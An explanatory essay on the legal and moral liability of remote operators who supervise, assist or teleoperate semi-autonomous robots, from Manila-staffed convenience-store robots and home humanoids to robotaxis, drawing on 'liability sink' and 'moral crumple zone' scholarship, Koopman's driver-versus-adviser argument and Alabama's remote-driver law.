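# Liability of remote operators who supervise semi-autonomous robots

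## What remote operators do and what a liability sink is

A remote operator is a person who watches, advises or controls a robot from another location, which may be across town or on another continent. Semi-autonomous robots do most of their work by themselves and depend on remote operators for the rest. For example, software stocks a shelf until a can falls over, or drives a taxi until a road crew closes the lane, and then an operator has to resolve the problem. Convenience stores in Japan and robotaxi fleets in American cities already work this way, and humanoid robots in private homes are due to follow at the end of 2026.

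When a semi-autonomous robot hurts someone, several parties might be liable. The developer made the robot and its software. The deployer runs it as a service and usually employs or contracts the remote operator, who was supervising the robot, at least on paper. The developer and deployer may be the same company. A liability sink is a person who bears legal liability for a system's failure despite having had little power to prevent it. Whether a remote operator is one depends a good deal on what the job involves.

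### Three roles

In remote control, also called teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements directly and continuously, typically through a headset or joysticks and a camera feed.

In remote supervision the robot acts by itself. The operator watches, and has the job of stepping in when it errs.

In remote assistance, the robot sends the operator a question or a request for a suggested path, and the operator answers without steering it. The operator does not have to watch anything between requests. The trucking company Aurora (2026), which led the drafting of an industry best practice on remote assistance, describes it as information or advice that leaves every safety-critical function to the vehicle.

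When assigning blame, it helps to ask who has to notice a problem. A supervisor has to notice it without being alerted. An assistant relies on the robot to detect the problem and request help, so if the robot fails to detect it, the assistant receives no request.

One person can pass through all three roles in a morning. For example, an operator in Manila might watch camera feeds from shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo for twenty minutes without needing to step in. Then a robot stops and sends a picture of a slot that is labeled green tea but holds barley tea. She chooses which tea it should load, and the robot carries on. A little later, a different robot drops a can. She puts on a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's arm with joysticks for a minute or two, then goes back to watching. The watching and the headset come from press reports of such work, but the label problem is invented.

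During those two minutes she was steering one robot and could not see the others, although she was nominally still supervising them unless a colleague had taken over her screens. If one of them had hit a shop assistant then, a log showing that she was on duty and responsible for that robot would be accurate but rather misleading.

### The work as it stands in late 2026

Japanese convenience stores are the clearest example of one operator watching many robots. Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, makes robotic arms that restock shelves from the back rooms of shops, and a Philippine company, Astro Robotics, employs the people who monitor them. Press reports about their working conditions come from a single investigation by the news site Rest of World. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reproduces its opening, which describes around 60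 young men and women in an office building in Manila's financial district who monitor machines in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores around the clock. The Brazilian magazine Exame relays more of the findings in *Empresas japonesas contratam trabalhadores filipinos para operar robôs remotamente* (2025). Workers told Rest of World that one person may supervise up to 50 robots at once, and a human takes over in about 4% of situations. The workers earn US$250 to US$315 a month, about as much as a call-centre agent there, and are outsourced labour without benefits such as health insurance or a pension.

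Telexistence gave a more favorable figure, claiming that the robots work without human help 98% of the time, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also reported that FamilyMart's monthly fee covers the remote workers, the robot and its maintenance. The 4% and 98% figures may not measure the same thing. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* gives the 4% as a share of time, which is hard to reconcile with 50 robots per person. Fifty robots that each needed a human for 4% of the time would, on average, keep two people busy. Either the 4% counts tasks, or colleagues share the takeovers, or 50 is a peak that operators seldom face. The staffing suggests the last of these, since 60 workers covering 300 stores would have five stores each if everybody were on duty at once, and fifteen each if they worked in three equal shifts.

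The job may also be temporary. Slashdot notes that the operators' work trains the systems meant to replace them. According to Qazinform's *Robots set to restock beverage shelves in Japan*, FamilyMart has announced drinks-restocking robots that can reposition fallen bottles automatically. Operators in Manila now use headsets to deal with that kind of mishap remotely.

Home robots are at an earlier stage. The American company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July 2026 that NEO was still expected in American homes at the end of the year. Customers elsewhere will wait until 2027 at the earliest, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. On this timetable the service has barely begun, so most of what follows is the company's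 own description of it.

When NEO cannot do a chore alone, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an expert, and lets that person connect by voice or by phone. The expert works in the United States, at the company's California headquarters according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a human is connected. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, which protects their privacy but may make it harder for the operator to see them and avoid hitting them with the robot's arm.

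Reporters have checked a little of this. SMARTmania recounts an early press trial in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a headset controlled all of these movements. These accounts of NEO do not include the experts' pay. They describe one person guiding one robot by appointment, which is close to pure remote control.

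Remote operators help pavement delivery robots in the same ways. They get the robots over crossings and around blocked kerbs, either by steering them or by advising them, depending on the company. There are few reliable public figures on these operators' pay and workload.

Far more is on record about robotaxis and driverless trucks because the American senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with questions about their remote staff. The table below is based on their replies, so its contents are company claims.

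| Company | Where the operators work | The most an operator can do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania; employees | Give information or advice | 12-hour day or night shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | 7¾ hours, with 10 minutes off for every 75 worked |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the car to stop | Not stated |
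| Nuro | United States | Give "limited, structured input" | Not stated |
| Tesla | Texas and California; employees | Take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | About 7½ hours in the seat, plus breaks |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Suggest a path; some US staff can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Staggered shifts, such as 9 pm to 6 am |
| Zoox | United States, several centres | Suggest a path | Not stated |

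Six of the seven companies describe only remote assistance, apart from Waymo's 2 mph prompt. Waymo told Markey that it had never used that function outside training, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) repeated the statement without testing it. Only Tesla says that its staff may drive its vehicles remotely. Zoox's letter is slightly ambiguous because it says that staff "monitor" the fleet but get involved only when a vehicle requests help. Whether remote assistance staff are advisers or drivers is disputed. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying even one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver.

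According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no company told the senator how often its operators intervene. The only outside account dates from 2021. Markey's original letter cited a former Waymo operator who reportedly said that year that he had to intervene around 30 times a day, whereas Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles for 2020. Those two numbers probably measure different events, and Waymo's system has changed a great deal since. All seven companies also claim that their vehicles will ignore unsafe advice, but US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

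Waymo also declined to give Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, but its web page *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. That works out at roughly 43 cars per agent and 34 rides for every hour an agent is on duty. Such a ratio means little without knowing which of the three roles it describes. Manila's shop-robot operators have a similar ratio, fifty robots each, but they have to watch all of them, whereas a Waymo agent has no set of cars to watch. Waymo's requests go to a common pool, each takes seconds, and the car has usually resolved its own question before the human answers.

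The only information about pay in the letters is Aurora's statement that its specialists are eligible for bonuses and equity. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the company oversees them through outside vendors.

### A humanoid clears the table

Suppose a humanoid robot is clearing the table after dinner in a customer's home. Its operator watches it from a control room, along with several other robots, each in a different house. The customer's father leans across to pick up his glasses just as the robot turns with a stack of plates, and its arm swings towards his face. The operator did not command the movement. She has a stop button on her desk, but she may not be looking at the right screen.

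No company described above offers exactly this. The example combines NEO's setting with the staffing of the Tokyo shops. It is plausible because one operator per robot is expensive for housework, and a company selling housework by subscription has good reason to give each operator more robots as the software improves.

Small changes to the story would greatly change the operator's position. If she had been wearing the headset and moving the arm herself, she would look much like a crane driver who failed to check the area. If the robot had asked her a few seconds earlier whether it could take the plates around on the left, and she had said yes, she would have given one piece of advice based on one picture. In the story as told, she was supervising remotely, and the complaint against her would be that she did nothing.

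### Sinks, sponges and crumple zones

The phrase "liability sink" comes from medicine, and applying it to robot operators extends it to a new field. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who must accept or reject the recommendation of an AI system that she cannot fully understand. The doctor absorbs liability for the system's errors, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine, but has little influence over how the system reaches its conclusions.

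"Liability sponge" is a looser term for someone in much the same position, a human kept in the system who absorbs liability that would otherwise fall on a company. "Moral crumple zone" is the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the occupants, but here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish's term covers blame of every kind, while "liability sink" covers only legal liability. The operator in the dining-room story could be a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink, or the reverse.

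### How responsibility reaches an operator

If the arm strikes the father, his most obvious route is a civil claim for negligence, which means failure to take the care that a reasonable person in that position would take. He would have to show that a reasonable operator would have seen the danger and pressed the button in time, and that this would have prevented his injury. The operator's position matters because a reasonable person watching eight robots cannot do everything that they could do if they were watching one.

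A claimant would probably want the operator's employer to pay, and vicarious liability exists for that purpose. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. But the claimant must first establish the employee's own wrong, as Lawton and colleagues explain for hospitals, and the same point applies directly here. Even when the company pays, the judgment still rests on a finding that the operator was at fault. Vicarious liability also attaches only to employers, so if a vendor in another country employs the operator, the claimant may need a separate argument to hold liable the deployer whose name is on the robot.

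Product liability makes the producer, rather than the operator, liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. In its modern form, the victim need not prove that the producer was careless, but must identify the defect and prove it. Lawton and colleagues warn that this can take expensive expert work when the software is opaque, and under the English rules software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. A robot plainly does count. Even so, a claim that the operator was not looking is much simpler to bring than a claim that the motion planner was defective, so claimants with limited money have reason to prefer it.

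In some legal systems, an employer that has compensated a victim can try to recover the money from the employee under a right of recourse. Under English law, a person held liable may seek a contribution from another party responsible for the same damage, so the operator or her employer could pursue the developer. They would then have the same difficulty proving a defect, and Lawton and colleagues point out that the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

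These money claims are largely theoretical against someone earning US$300 a month, because there is nothing to collect. But prosecutors can also charge an individual whose carelessness causes death or serious injury, generally only if it was worse than an ordinary mistake. An employer can pay damages on an employee's behalf, but the employee has to serve any criminal sentence herself.

A company can dismiss an operator without going to court, and the companies' replies to Markey openly describe their internal discipline. May Mobility dismisses an assistant whose errors persist, or are severe enough, despite repeated correction. Waymo imposes what it calls "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training, and measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. Tesla immediately removes operators from duty, and may dismiss them, for operating while drowsy. Rules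 like these may be sensible safety practice, but they also mean that an operator can lose her livelihood within days, long before anyone has examined the software.

The public can be just as quick to blame the operator, because a story about the person on duty is easier to tell than one about how the AI was trained. Operators can also blame themselves. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as frequent "second victims" of the accidents they are involved in. Clinicians often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Lawton and colleagues expect the experience to be worse when an AI system made the error and nobody can explain why, because the clinician then cannot learn from it.

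## The view that operators are blamed for failures they do not control

Writers who warn about liability sinks and moral crumple zones share the premise that it is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the first condition the control principle, and gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off on the road. She is blameless for the damage if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

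A driver who had skipped her checks for years would have no more control over a wheel as it came off than a careful driver would, but she would still be to blame, because she could have prevented the accident earlier. Whether an operator is to blame therefore depends on what she could have done beforehand and what other people could have done, as well as on what she could do in the last second.

Suppose the operator in the dining-room example is supervising eight homes. She did not choose how fast the arm moves or how many homes appear on her screens. She knew that a robot might hit somebody, but had no warning that this one was about to. Her stop button gave her some control. The most defensible form of the view is that operators have some control but are blamed out of proportion to it, while people who had more control are blamed less.

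Companies and regulators may turn operators into liability sinks partly as a side effect of trying to make sure that somebody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the users, designers and owners of a machine that learns may all lack enough control over it to deserve blame, which leaves a "responsibility gap". One practical answer is to keep a human in the loop. But as Porter, Ryan and Habli point out, the nearest operator can then absorb blame and liability for failures of the whole system.

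### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The best-known historical evidence comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which compares what operators faced in accidents with how the press and officials described those operators afterwards. It does not offer new findings about what caused the accidents.

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left the valves shut after a test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out.

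Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were shut. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to what accounts of it left out. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. Workers had instructions to test valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story opened with operators who "could not tell what was happening in the reactor", and mentioned only at the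 end that control rooms are often badly designed.

The official account was more balanced than the press coverage, though not entirely balanced. The presidential commission found systemic problems, and one of its central recommendations was to improve the design of controls and displays. But it also wrote, early in its report, that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may well be true, but it is a weak criticism of operators whose instruments indicated too much water.

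Air France 447 is a harder case for Elish. On a 2009 flight from Brazil to France, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that would stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although every pilot learns to push it down in a stall. Elish herself says the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

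The aircraft then gave the pilots misleading signals. At very steep angles, the computer treated its reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

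The French investigators named several causes, including the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

The pilots made a basic error, and the coverage was still lopsided. I do not think these facts conflict, but together they make this case weaker evidence of blameless operators than Three Mile Island is.

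Elish's most general argument concerns certification, the process by which a regulator approves an autopilot. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified time to take over. Once it has done that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. The same could happen in the dining room. Suppose the deployer's specification requires the robot to send live video and obey the stop button. If the log shows after an accident that the video arrived and the button worked, the failure to press the button looks like the only fault.

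Elish does not claim that operators are blamed after every accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the New York Times reported a computer malfunction rather than a technician's mistake. She suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already put the fault on the manufacturer. The technician also had no way to tell that the machine had failed, apart from patients' reports of pain. On this reasoning, a remote operator is more likely to be blamed. An injury in a home is immediately obvious, and a recording probably shows that the arm's movement towards the father's face was visible on the screen in front of her, whether or not she was looking.

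These cases are good evidence that early accounts of an accident can lean towards blaming the operator. They cannot show how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. She also says that her subject is cultural blame, mainly in America, not legal liability.

### Why the injured party sues the last person in the chain

Lawton and colleagues make the legal half of the argument, for doctors who use AI under English law. They start with the doctor's role before any accident. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision. Developers benefit from this, because a tool that only supports a doctor's decision reaches the market more quickly and cheaply than one that makes a diagnosis. The doctor therefore has the final decision whether or not she can check the AI's output.

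Lawton and colleagues call the doctor a "softer target" when a patient comes to harm. A negligence claim against her needs less evidence than a claim against anyone further back in the causal chain, and the path from her decision to the injury is short. Her employer is vicariously liable, so someone can pay the damages.

The father's lawyer would find the operator an attractive defendant for some of the same reasons. A record shows who was on duty, and she had a button that she did not press. But unlike the doctor, a supervisor who did not notice the arm made no decision. The comparison fits remote assistance much better, because an operator who approved the robot's path around the table has accepted a machine's recommendation, much as the doctor did.

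It is also hard to say what a careful supervisor would have done. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that nobody has settled what B is for a person overseeing an AI system, and that courts tend to infer from the accident itself that someone must have failed to take a precaution.

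For an operator with many screens, B includes the safety lost in the other homes. Suppose she divides her attention equally among eight homes with equal risks, and each home's protection is proportional to the attention it gets. Watching only the dining room would raise that home's share from one eighth to the whole, a gain of seven eighths. The other seven homes would each lose an eighth, for a total loss of seven eighths. Because the burden equals the benefit, she is not negligent under the formula for looking elsewhere, unless something had indicated that the dining room was more dangerous. The deployer's calculation is different because it can protect all eight homes better by paying for a second operator.

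The law, as well as the cost of experts, makes a claim against the maker harder. According to Lawton and colleagues, the English product liability rules assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later software updates and anything the system learns after delivery do not count. Producers also have a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge at the time. The maker of a household robot may update it every few weeks, so the software running during an accident may not have existed when the robot was delivered.

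There may not even be a faulty part. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component meets its specification. The father could be hurt even if the arm moved at its approved speed and the video arrived with its normal delay. His lawyer would then have to challenge the design of the whole service. The European Union has since made proof easier in technically complex cases, but Lawton and colleagues were describing English law in 2024.

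Finally, the doctor can seek a share of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The doctor then faces the same difficulties with the product claim as the patient, and a contract term may rule out a contribution.

1X makes the household robot NEO and also employs the people who operate it, so if it has to pay for an operator's mistake, the cost falls on the company that designed the robot. When a separate vendor does the operating work, as with the Japanese shop robots, the cost can fall on a company that did not design the robot. A small vendor competing for a large customer's contract probably cannot refuse a clause that makes it pay for accidents.

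Lawton and colleagues also mention a claim against the hospital for its own failures, such as poor training. The equivalent claim against a deployer would be that it gave one person too many homes to watch. That looks like the father's most natural complaint, and it does not require him to show that the operator was careless.

### Where an operator is unlike a doctor

The doctor in this argument works for a hospital that is liable for her mistakes. If a robot operator is outsourced, proving her careless may make the vendor liable but not the deployer, unless a court decides that her relationship with the deployer is close enough to employment. A claimant therefore has less reason to build a case on her carelessness.

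Doctors usually have professional indemnity as well, which provides lawyers to defend them. An operator on US$300 a month is unlikely to have either. This makes her less worth suing, but it also leaves her with less help if she faces prosecution or an internal investigation.

Operators also have less discretion than doctors. A doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and reject the AI's recommendation, and is trained to do so, whereas an operator has a camera view and perhaps a few seconds to decide. The operator therefore has a better excuse than the doctor, and a court applying an ordinary standard of reasonable care ought to recognise that.

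Distance helps a remote operator in civil cases. Someone injured in Ohio would have to sue an operator in Manila and enforce the judgment there, while the deployer probably has an office and assets in the United States. But distance may also make it harder for the operator to get evidence, since the robot, the witnesses and the software logs are all in another country or controlled by companies with an interest in the outcome.

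These differences suggest that an overseas operator is less likely than a doctor to bear civil liability. The view is strongest as a narrower claim that her alleged mistake may still determine which company pays, and that she may lose her job over it without a proper chance to respond.

### The means to object

If an operator is accountable for a system, it seems only fair that she should be able to question what it does and overrule it, a demand called operator contestability. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) supports a similar demand in medicine. The team had clinicians hold mock consultations with actors playing patients, using a simulated AI tool that gave varying amounts of information and direction. The clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, and the white paper concludes that preserving clinicians' autonomy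 is therefore crucial.

The study records what people in Britain expected, not what a court would decide. Its title refers to the risk that clinicians will turn the AI off. A doctor can do that and go back to practising medicine in the usual way, but an operator whose whole job is to watch robots does not have that option.

Explaining the robot's behaviour to the operator would not be enough either. *Let Me Take Over* argues that an explanation of a system's decision does not by itself enable anyone to contest it, because whether the decision was right can depend on its wider context. In the dining room, the operator can use the stop button to contest one movement of the arm, but not the speed limit for arms near people or the decision to assign her eight homes.

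An operator needs somebody to complain to. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) distinguishes being able to raise a challenge from being owed an answer. Being owed an answer requires a named recipient who has authority over the matter in dispute and must respond with reasons. It also requires a defined way of making changes. In the paper's example, a hospital's sepsis warning system could record each time a clinician dismissed an alert, but the dismissals had consequences for the institution only where someone measured and reviewed the pattern.

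A right to object can increase an operator's risk of liability unless someone else has a duty to act on her objections. Suppose she stops the same robot eleven times in a month because its arm swings too close to people. If an engineer reads the log of these stops and slows the arm down, the operator has done her job well. But if nobody reads it, the log becomes evidence that she knew about the danger and kept working.

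Operators can also be blamed for overriding a machine. Htin describes social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare. If they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing its bias. A remote operator could face the same dilemma every time she considers stopping a robot that is probably fine, especially if her employer measures how quickly she works.

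### The same diagnosis for AI in general

Kroll and colleagues apply this argument beyond robots. Under the heading "Kick the Can", they describe organisations that push difficult decisions down to operators and users, and can then blame a bad outcome on misuse or a failure to follow procedure. In one of their examples, a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine and the nurse gets the blame for failing to catch it. They compare this with early factory automation, when owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers. Safety engineers eventually responded by designing machines that would not proceed until the worker had taken the necessary precaution.

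*The Accountability Vacuum*, an essay on AIhub, adds that systems sold as autonomous often depend on human labour that customers do not see, including junior operators on short-term contracts. A company selling a housekeeping robot has some reason to keep its operators out of customers' sight until there is an accident, when it has as much reason to point out that an operator was on duty.

The later work, however, mostly applies Elish's thesis more widely and does not independently confirm it. Kroll and colleagues cite her and reuse Air France 447, and both they and Htin rely on the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. The later work adds Chernobyl, where operators also took much of the blame, but the supporting evidence is still a fairly small set of famous accidents.

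### Careless operators, and whether anyone is left to answer

The control principle rightly does not excuse careless operators. An operator who mutes an alarm to avoid being disturbed, or leaves her desk without telling anyone, has given up control that she had. Like the driver who skipped her checks, she is to blame even though she could do nothing by the time the arm moved.

Cases are difficult when the job itself encourages the lapse. The safety driver in the Uber crash had reportedly been streaming a television programme, which Htin treats as an example of what happens to attention when people passively monitor a reliable system. That seems too generous, because choosing to watch something else is different from losing concentration, even if boredom makes the choice more likely. But a deployer that can predict the boredom shares responsibility for what follows, even if the operator was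 also at fault.

The other objection, which is Matthias's gap again, is that nobody is responsible if operators escape blame and the developers could not have predicted what the robot would do. *Instrumental Robots* replies that unpredictability does not excuse people who knew about it when they chose to use the machine. An unpredictable chess engine harms nobody, but anyone who sends an armed robot into combat without being able to predict what it will do is reckless and responsible for the result.

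A robot carrying plates is much less dangerous than an armed one, and a deployer that had tested it thoroughly might not have been reckless, or even negligent, when it hurt the father. For such cases, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes "strict moral answerability". It applies to the person or organisation that deploys an AI agent and could have taken precautions beforehand, whether or not they were at fault. Those who are answerable in this sense owe others an account of their reasons, but they are not necessarily guilty of anything.

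Baum and colleagues write mainly about software agents, but part of their argument fits control rooms well. They use an older theory that divides a supervisor's work into five tasks: planning what the machine will do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. In a household-robot service, the developer and deployer would do nearly all of the planning and instructing, and would decide what to change afterwards. The operator would only monitor and intervene. On this account, the companies owe the father an explanation even if the operator did nothing wrong, because they could have slowed the arm or given her fewer homes to supervise beforehand.

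Moral answerability does not settle who pays his medical bills or require companies to stop investigating their operators' mistakes. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with strong safety records that avoid treating individual blame as the main remedy but still make clear who is accountable for each decision. In the dining room case, a named person at the deployer would have approved the assignment of eight homes per operator and would have the authority to change that number.

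## Driver or adviser: two views of the remote command

A robotaxi stops at a junction because its software cannot detect whether the traffic light is red or green. The car sends a picture to a remote operator, who clicks "green". But the light is red, and the car pulls out and hits a cyclist.

On the driver view, the operator owed the cyclist a driver's duty of care because her click predictably made the car move. On the adviser view, the car was driving itself, and her click was one of many inputs to its software.

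The choice may determine whether the cyclist can claim for negligence or has to prove a product defect, which is harder. If the operator counts as a driver, she may need a licence valid where the car is, and a prosecutor may be able to charge her with a traffic offence.

### Koopman's shuttle

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman defends the driver view with a thought experiment. He imagines a shuttle that follows a painted line or a guide wire along a public road, so the only driving left is stopping at red lights and going at green ones. He then changes the human's job a little at a time.

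In the first case, a person sits in the shuttle with an accelerator and a brake but no steering wheel. She mistakes a red light for a green one, accelerates and hits someone. She is plainly a driver even though she doesn't steer, and she failed to take reasonable care. The victim can claim against both her and her employer. In a variant, freelance drivers fit their own cars with a box that does the steering. They are drivers too, but it is less clear whether the ride-hailing company has to pay for their mistakes, because they may be contractors rather than employees.

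Koopman next moves the driver to a remote operations centre and gives her a video feed and realistic controls. If the equipment works and a reasonable person would have seen the red light on the screen, she is as responsible as before. He then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons on a touchscreen. She still decides when the shuttle moves, so she is still driving it.

Then software takes over responding to the traffic lights. The operator watches, presses "stop" if the shuttle is about to run a red light, and presses "go" if it gets stuck at a green one. This is remote supervision, and Koopman holds her responsible for failing to press "stop" as well as for wrongly pressing "go". A later version of the software stops the shuttle whenever it has low confidence in the light's color and displays the question "Is this light green or red?", which she answers with the same two buttons.

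Eventually the software is reliable enough that nobody has to watch it. The operators now sit in a call centre and connect to a shuttle only when it sends a query about a traffic light. In Koopman's view, whoever takes the call is the driver until it ends. After a crash, investigators discover that each button press is an input to a machine-learning system and does not control the motor in the conventional way. The system can be described as making all the driving decisions, but its training practically guarantees that it will go when an operator presses "go", because the operator's role is to decide whether the shuttle should go.

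Finally, the company wants to tell investors that its shuttles are fully autonomous. It renames the operators "remote assistants" and announces that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", a phrase that Koopman adapts from a Waymo statement. The equipment, software and task stay the same, but the company now claims that no person was driving and that any crash must result from a design defect.

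### Where responsibility could change

Koopman is right that renaming the job cannot remove the responsibility. Motional gave a mild example of such renaming in its letter to Markey, where it denied using "Remote Assistance Operators" and said it uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance", whose agents approve or suggest a path when a car signals for help.

However, small changes can add up to a large one even if none looks decisive. Some of Koopman's changes affect what the operator can reasonably do. When the software takes over the lights, she no longer chooses each movement and has to notice errors instead. When she moves to the call centre, she also loses the context that a driver picks up on the way to the junction. She first sees the scene when the software is already having trouble interpreting it.

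The thought experiment makes the operator's mistake easy to judge, because Koopman assumes that a reasonable operator would have seen the red light and sets aside no-win situations. Real requests probably include many pictures that a careful person could misread, such as a signal half hidden by a lorry. An operator who misreads one of those has a duty of care but has not necessarily breached it.

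The other assumption is that the machine will nearly always follow the operator's answer. Suppose operators wrongly answered "green" 1,000 times. The answer would in practice be a command if the shuttles drove into the junction 990 times, but "advice" would be a fair description if they detected crossing traffic and stayed out 990 times. A company could measure this by giving its vehicles wrong answers in simulation.

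It would need to do so separately for each kind of question. A car can detect a cyclist in its path whatever the operator tells it. But if it requested help because it could not tell the colour of a traffic light, it has no good way to check the operator's answer. The car may therefore be least able to reject bad advice on the question it needed help with.

Under Koopman's test, a remote operator is driving if their advice is highly likely to change the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. An operator who checks whether a car's seats are clean is not driving by that test. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier Koopman essay, lists harder tasks: deciding whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, whether to enter the opposing lane to get around an obstruction, and whether a car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. These look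 like driving decisions even if the operator makes them by choosing from a menu.

A remote operator can owe a duty of care without owing everything that a driver owes. For example, a worker who waves a lorry backwards into a yard has to look behind it, while the driver has to keep checking the mirrors. Both may be at fault if it hits someone. Koopman seems to accept something like this in an interview with the journalist Junko Yoshida in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*. He calls the choice between "driver" and "non-driver" a "false dichotomy" and divides the human work into twelve roles.

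### Alabama's remote drivers

Some legislators have written the driver view of remote control into law. *Alabama (2019) SB 47 (Autonomous Commercial Vehicles)* treats a person who drives a commercial vehicle remotely as its operator for traffic law and criminal charges. She must hold the class of licence that a driver in the cab would need. After an accident, she is deemed to have consented to alcohol and drug tests wherever she is. Local police can help arrange the tests, and the act provides for extradition. The vehicle must carry at least $2 million of liability cover. The rule on remote drivers remains in the state's code as *Teleoperation Systems; Remote Driver of Vehicle Considered Its Operator* (2026).

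Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas at Austin, explained the consequences to Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. A victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the remote driver, whose employer can be vicariously liable, and can still bring product claims against the maker.

Alabama's act does not go as far as Koopman. It defines a remote driver as someone outside the vehicle who "is able to perform the entire dynamic driving task", which means all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, but not choosing destinations. An operator who can only answer a question about a traffic light cannot do all of this work. When an automated system drives the vehicle, the act treats the owner or lessee as the operator under traffic law. The remote operator with pedals would therefore be held responsible as a driver, but the one in the call centre probably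 would not.

The act also does not change existing civil liability rules. A state legislature can declare that its rules apply to a remote driver in Manila, but it would need the cooperation of the Philippine authorities to test her blood or bring her to court.

### The case for the adviser

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, put the adviser view to a Senate committee on 4 February 2026. Under questioning, he said that remote operators in the Philippines provide "an input" while the vehicle stays in charge of the dynamic driving task. Waymo calls its software the Waymo Driver, and Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) opens with the company's mission to be "the world's most trusted driver".

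Politicians in both parties were unconvinced. The Republican congressman Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate and called the same people "remote vehicle operators". The day before the hearing, Markey had warned that a hostile group might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). The commentator Andrew Miller (2026), by contrast, complained that people were treating an ordinary partnership between humans and machines as a shameful secret.

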